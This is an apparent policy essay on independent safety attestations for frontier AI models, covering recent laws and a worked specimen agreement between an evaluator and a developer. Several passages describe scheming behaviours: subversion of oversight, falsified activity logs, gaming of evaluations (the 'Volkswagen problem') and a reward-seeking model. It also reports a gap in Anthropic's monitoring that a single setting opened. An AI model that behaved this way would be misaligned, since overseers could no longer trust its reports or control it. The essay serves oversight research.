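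California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. But the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a promise there not to release a model over an evaluator's objection would be enforceable.

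An adverse opinion could also matter indirectly under SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called its model safe would find it harder to rely on that exception if an evaluator had just told it the opposite. The act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to company managers. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so an employee who confides in an embedded evaluator cannot count on the same protection.

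New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An evaluator's objection would have been strong evidence in a case under that prohibition, but the amendments removed the prohibition.

The European rules go furthest. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test models that pose systemic risk, but lets them do it themselves. Under the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, outside evaluators should test these models too. The exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on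 safety and security, which contains this commitment, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the code, the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must give the European AI Office any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used none. An evaluator's objection may therefore reach the European Commission, which can carry out its own evaluation and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which is the closest these rules come to giving an outside warning its own legal status.

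As proposed in 2025, the California bill SB 813 would have the state license private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm a certified model had caused, its developer could use the certificate as a defence. A developer refused a certificate could still release the model, but without that defence. This would give developers a reason to seek an outside opinion, which most current rules do not. It would also encourage opinion shopping, since the certifiers would be competing for developers' business.

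## How could an AI safety attestation resist these pressures?

An attestation would better resist pressure if the evaluator and the developer agreed on its terms before testing began, and if the public could see every examination a developer had started, including any it abandoned. Most proposals researchers published in 2026 concern evaluators' access and independence. They contain less about what should happen after an adverse opinion, when the developer may repair the model, narrow the question or look for another evaluator. A specimen attestation can combine these proposals with rules from auditing, though nobody has tried the combination on an AI developer.

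### What researchers have proposed

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's own safety claims and report the results publicly. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to build frontier models. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors:

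- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. A single logged attempt would refute the claim about internal deployment, but the claim about the model's tendencies is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

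Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to argue for outside audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage and colleagues give rough costs and example conclusions for their assurance levels. At Level 1, which they loosely estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, for $1 million or more, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Level 3 would take several years of access to everything relevant, and someone other than the company would pay. They thought this might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

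Even a Level 2 conclusion would not settle whether to deploy the model, since the company might have followed a bad procedure.

Several groups doubt that a model's release is the right time to examine it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can see these earlier stages, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that their access produces useful results. An attestation is one answer, because the evaluator must turn what it has seen into a conclusion that others can challenge.

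### A specimen attestation

Suppose that a developer called Larkfield wants to sell a model called Heron to businesses, and that an evaluator called Alder will examine it. Before Alder starts, they agree to these terms:

| Clause | Specimen term | Pressure it meets | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and deployment | Heron, checkpoint 14, sold to businesses with version 3 of its filters, will not enable a hacking attack that costs over $100 million within six months | Narrow questions, swapped checkpoints | Moderate: evaluators did not verify the final version in two known cases |
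| Conclusions | Supported, supported with exceptions, adverse, or unable to conclude | Softened wording | Long use in auditing, effect unmeasured |
| Threshold | Adverse if Alder puts the chance of such an attack above 5% | Moving the standard after seeing the results | Accepted practice in science, untested here |
| Appointment and pay | A common pool picks Alder by lot and pays a fixed fee | Capture, shopping | Strong for the Gujarat package, untested in AI |
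| Access | Alder sees what Larkfield's own risk assessors see, and lists every refusal | Scope limitations | Moderate: early AI pilots |
| Register | Alder makes a public entry before it receives the model | Hidden or abandoned examinations | Good reasoning, but companies shopped for auditors despite disclosure |
| Publication | Alder publishes without approval and marks redactions | Suppression | AI precedents, effect unmeasured |
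| Departure | Alder explains publicly why it left and briefs its successor | Quiet dismissal | Weak |
| Re-examination | Alder tests any repaired version | Unverified repairs | Moderate: re-checks were part of the Gujarat package |
| Answer | Larkfield responds publicly within 14 days, and before release | Ignored opinions | Indirect: Gujarat's dirtiest plants, which had most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts |

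The claim has to identify the system precisely enough for readers to know when the claim no longer applies. If Larkfield connects Heron to a new tool or loosens a filter, the attestation lapses until Alder has reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse after such changes, although they acknowledge that nobody yet agrees how big a change must be to count. They suggest that auditors use a statistical signature of a model's behaviour to check that customers are using the version the auditors examined.

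Larkfield's engineers use Heron too, so internal deployment needs its own attestation. No release date would prompt this attestation, so Larkfield could renew it every three months.

A developer that writes its own claim can leave out the worst danger. Larkfield therefore has to show Alder which risks its staff rate highest, and Alder says publicly if the claim omits any of them. OpenAI likewise considers evaluation reports most useful when they specify which claim the test was designed to examine.

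The hardest conclusion to write rules for is "unable to conclude". In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should halt development if tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, although the auditing standards they cite would normally call for a disclaimer of opinion.

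In the specimen, what Larkfield must do when Alder cannot reach a conclusion depends on the reason. If Larkfield refused access, it has to respond as it would to an adverse opinion. If the tests themselves were inadequate, as Apollo judged its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 to be, Larkfield only has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart could fairly object that a model is no safer when its developer is not to blame for the uncertainty. But they also think that many of the assumptions behind current tests cannot be justified, so their rule could stop most frontier development, and few developers would accept it voluntarily.

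The threshold formula gives a figure only after someone decides how bad each error would be. Larkfield would benefit from a high threshold and a cautious evaluator might prefer a low one, so neither should choose it alone. Governments could set an acceptable level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how to stay below it, an idea Brundage and colleagues mention without endorsing. Alder also publishes its own estimate, preferably as a range, so a reader who prefers a 2% threshold can disagree with a favourable opinion.

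Fixing the criteria in advance stops Alder from deciding, after a bad result, that the test was never important. It could also lead Alder to ignore problems that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria. So if Heron unexpectedly turns out to falsify its own activity logs, Alder reports this separately and can ask to widen the claim.

### Who pays, and what the evaluator can see

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay for a common pool of evaluators. They favour insurers and regulators because both want accurate estimates of risk. The sums are small for the industry. They estimate that twenty Level 1 examinations a year would cost at most $12 million, and twenty Level 2 examinations at least $20 million.

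Until a pool exists, Larkfield would have to choose and pay Alder itself, which leaves much of the pressure in place. It could at least pay the whole fee in advance. Alder could keep conflicted staff off the work, as Apollo Research does with anyone who has a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. The attestation would also name the person who led the work, so readers could see if Larkfield had asked for a different team leader.

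Under the access clause, Alder gets whatever it asks for unless Larkfield gives a specific reason to refuse, a rule that GovAI recommends. Such access can reveal weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. In a three-week review of Anthropic's monitoring systems, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitors no longer covered it. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been far from obvious to someone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

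### The register

Alder records the engagement in a public register before Larkfield gives it the model. The entry names both organisations and states the claim, the checkpoint and the planned end date. When the work stops, Alder adds its conclusion or the reason there is none. If the end date passes and Alder has added neither, journalists and customers can ask why.

Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each company's safety policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. A list of conclusions would omit an examination that ended without one, so the specimen register lists examinations before they reach a conclusion. GovAI points out that reviews held only at the developer's discretion may also be unrepresentative, because a developer is more willing to commission one when it expects a good result. The register cannot correct for examinations that never began,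 but it would show long gaps between those that did.

A developer could also ask several evaluators for an informal view before opening an engagement with any of them. To prevent this, evaluators would have to honestly register any discussion in which they gave an opinion on an unreleased model. Private conversations are easy to hide, so this is probably the weakest point in the clause.

### After an adverse opinion

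Alder publishes its conclusion before Heron goes on sale, even if some technical details have to wait until Larkfield fixes a security hole. Larkfield has ten days to correct factual errors and to ask for redactions that protect security, trade secrets or other people's information. Alder marks each redaction and, as GovAI recommends, says whether its conclusion depends on the hidden material. METR and Redwood Research explained the significance of redactions this way in their report on the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI had the right to remove almost any non-public information.

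If Alder leaves early, it publishes the reason, its findings so far and a list of any access that Larkfield refused. It also briefs the next evaluator. These duties resemble the American rules on changing auditors and giving second opinions. The effect of those rules on opinion shopping is uncertain.

When Larkfield repairs the model, Alder repeats its original tests and adds new ones that Larkfield has not seen, because a filter can learn to block a known attack without blocking similar ones. Larkfield must not read Alder's tests or train on them. A repair may also teach the model to hide the behaviour. The training-run assessments that Apollo Research proposes would help with this, because they can cover how the developer responded to warning signs.

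Larkfield must then publish which findings it accepts, what it will do about them and by when, and why it rejects the rest. It may still release Heron after that. A veto would let a private evaluator that answers only to its donors or clients make a decision with large public consequences. If Larkfield ignores a serious finding, Alder can take it to the board. GovAI would eventually let evaluators go further and send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

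Without some duty of this kind, the other clauses may achieve little. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. The public also knows little about how developers respond. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses publicly available evidence of companies' responses, and such studies would have more evidence if developers regularly published their answers.

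### One adverse opinion, then a second evaluator

Suppose Alder examines checkpoint 14 in March, puts the risk at 7% and gives an adverse opinion. Larkfield changes the filters and trains the model a little more, producing checkpoint 17. It then gives another evaluator, Birch, five days to determine only whether the new version refuses dangerous hacking requests in English. Birch finds that it does, and in April Larkfield launches Heron, announcing that an independent evaluator has found it safe.

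Larkfield need not be dishonest to do this. It may believe that the repair worked, and Alder may have had no staff free in April. But what the public learns depends on the safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the public learns without it | What the public learns with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and deployment | Birch found Heron safe | Birch tested only English requests to checkpoint 17 |
| Conclusions and threshold | Alder suggested "further work" | Alder's opinion was adverse: 7% against a limit of 5% |
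| Appointment and pay | Birch is independent, according to Larkfield | Whether the pool or Larkfield chose Birch, and who paid |
| Access | Nothing about what Birch could not see | Birch had five days and did not receive Alder's tests |
| Register | One examination took place | Two took place, a few weeks apart |
| Publication | Birch's opinion | Both opinions, with the method of attack redacted |
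| Departure | Nothing about why Alder stopped | Alder did not check the repair, and why |
| Re-examination | Larkfield says it fixed the problem | Whether Alder's attacks still work |
| Answer | Nothing | Why Larkfield thinks the risk is now acceptable |

Some safeguards depend on others. If Alder had no right to publish, readers would learn from the register that its work had ended, but not whether Alder had found a danger or run out of time. Without a register, Larkfield could end the engagement a day before Alder reached a conclusion, even if Alder had the right to publish.

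The missing information can change the decision. In the earlier example, 2% of new models were hazardous, and an evaluator's tests caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 16% of the rest. With the same figures, someone who knows only about Birch's clean opinion would put the risk at 1%. Someone who knows about both opinions would put it at 3.5%, if the repair did nothing and the two evaluators' errors are independent. Heron's risk would then be below the 5% threshold, and Larkfield could defend the release.

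But Birch had little time and was asked a narrow question. If its tests would catch only 30% of hazardous models, the risk is 6%, which is above the threshold. The risk falls to about 3% if the repair removed half the danger. Whether Larkfield should release Heron therefore depends on how well the repair worked, and repeating Alder's tests is the most direct way to find out. If the repair worked, Larkfield would benefit too, because Alder could replace its adverse opinion with a favourable one.

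### Scoring evaluators whose warnings prevent the harm

If a repair prevents the attack that Alder predicted, evidence of Alder's skill has to come from models it approved, repeated examinations, and predictions that a repair does not affect.

The simplest method is to count serious incidents after clean opinions, because developers normally release those models. The register supplies the total number of opinions, which is needed to interpret the count. But serious incidents are rare. Suppose 1% of the models one evaluator approves later cause a serious incident, compared with 2% for a worse evaluator. After 50 clean opinions, the better evaluator has a 60% chance of having had no serious incidents, and the worse one has a 36% chance. Telling them apart with any confidence would take hundreds of opinions. Evaluators who take on the riskiest models would also look worse than they are.

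Having a second team blindly re-test the same claim with the same access provides evidence sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could inspect audits by having another auditor repeat them, and could use agreement between auditors as one measure of quality. The body should choose the audits at random, from those with favourable conclusions as well as adverse ones. If it re-tested only rejected models, it would learn about false alarms but not about missed hazards. Even with random selection, two teams can agree because they share a weak method.

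Planted flaws avoid this problem because the correct answer is known. A trusted organisation could train some copies of a model to misbehave in a specific way, mix them with ordinary copies and ask evaluators to tell them apart. One recent result suggests the test would not be easy. GovAI describes a reward-seeking Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it.

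The ordinary copies matter as much as the flawed ones, since an evaluator who flagged everything would catch every planted flaw. Using more copies also makes the estimated detection rate more precise. If an evaluator finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Finding 60 of 100 narrows the range to 50% to 70%. Even a precise estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and an evaluator may do worse with a problem that arises by accident in training.

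Evaluators can also give probabilities for events that will be observable whether or not the developer releases the model. For example, Alder might give an 80% chance that another team with the same access will get past checkpoint 14's filters within 40 hours. Larkfield can let a team try this even after withdrawing that checkpoint. The Brier score for the forecast is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the team succeeds, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it fails. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so Alder's average over many forecasts has to be below that to show any skill. These scores give little direct evidence of how well an evaluator can predict rare disasters, because an evaluator could be good at predicting jailbreaks and still badly misjudge how often they lead to a $100 million attack.

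A pool could give more work to evaluators with better scores, much as the Gujarat scheme paid accurate auditors more. The scores should combine several methods, and the planted flaws should change often. Otherwise, evaluators will learn to find planted flaws instead of real ones.

### Too few evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, also found few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments (2025). Choosing evaluators by lot achieves less if only two groups can test for scheming, and repeating examinations would take staff away from new ones.

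The shortage of experts is a good reason to start with the largest developers and the most dangerous claims. It does not justify postponing the clauses on the register, publication and the developer's answer, which need very few extra staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do some of the work and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. AI agents can also help, but their work needs checking. According to GovAI, METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face incident to agents that were often unreliable.

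### Secrecy

Developers have legitimate secrets, and an entry in a public register could reveal an unannounced model. The entry could stay sealed until the model's release or for three months, whichever came first, with only the date and the evaluator's name visible. Evaluators can examine the most sensitive material in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers. GovAI adds that a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a developer has shared them. A developer might therefore refuse access on its lawyers' advice even if it had nothing to hide from the evaluator.

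Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold evidence than to withhold a conclusion. Alder can say that its opinion is adverse and concerns hacking without explaining how to carry out the attack or how Larkfield trained Heron.

### Evaluators who become too cautious

If the public hears about every missed hazard but never about needless delays, evaluators will have a reason to object too often. Mixing ordinary copies with those that have planted flaws would expose some of this, because an over-cautious evaluator would flag the ordinary copies too. A fixed threshold also helps, but only if the evaluator reports its probabilities honestly, since it could report 6% instead of 4% to justify an objection.

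Evaluators might avoid adverse opinions for fear that a developer would sue over lost sales, or favourable ones for fear that victims of an attack would sue. Brundage and colleagues worry that the risk of being sued would lead evaluators to decline to examine the riskiest models. They propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, designed so that someone remains liable for the harm.

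An evaluator could also avoid being wrong by always answering "unable to conclude". The register would show how often each evaluator gave that answer. A high rate might be justified if models have become better at recognising tests, but readers could at least compare evaluators who examined similar models.

### Developers who refuse or withdraw

Larkfield can decline these terms or leave the scheme after a bad result. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit its current assessors. The specimen omits an exit clause, discussed by GovAI, that would let the developer block the findings while the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might attract more developers by making the terms easier to accept, but it would hide adverse opinions from the public in the cases where they matter most.

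Evaluators can make it more awkward for a developer to refuse their terms by all asking for the same ones. SecureBio already applies published principles to every assessment, based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Governments could require an attestation before buying AI services, and insurers could charge developers more if they don't have one. None of this would affect a developer that does not sell to governments and can do without insurance.

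Reliable coverage probably requires a law. GovAI reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. This goes further than the California and New York laws, but an auditor can confirm that a developer complies without giving an opinion on whether it should deploy a particular model.

### False reassurance

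People may read any attestation as proof that a model is safe. GovAI raises a similar concern about announcing only that a review has taken place, since readers could mistake participation for evidence of good practice and feel falsely secure. A detailed attestation carries more authority than an announcement, so a mistaken one could do more harm.

Heron might also behave well only because it recognises Alder's tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) use the term "Volkswagen problem" for the need to protect evaluations against deception, after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A register and an independent fee would not prevent this. Alder would need access to earlier checkpoints, the model's internal workings and records of its real use, and it would have to choose "unable to conclude" if those were not enough.

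Alder can reduce the misunderstanding by stating the period covered, the excluded risks and its estimate of the remaining danger in the opening lines, and the contract can forbid Larkfield to advertise the conclusion without them. Brundage and colleagues warn that if legislators gave developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits, almost everyone would be worse off than with no such scheme. With that protection, Larkfield could cite Birch's five-day test in its defence if victims sued over an attack that Alder had predicted.
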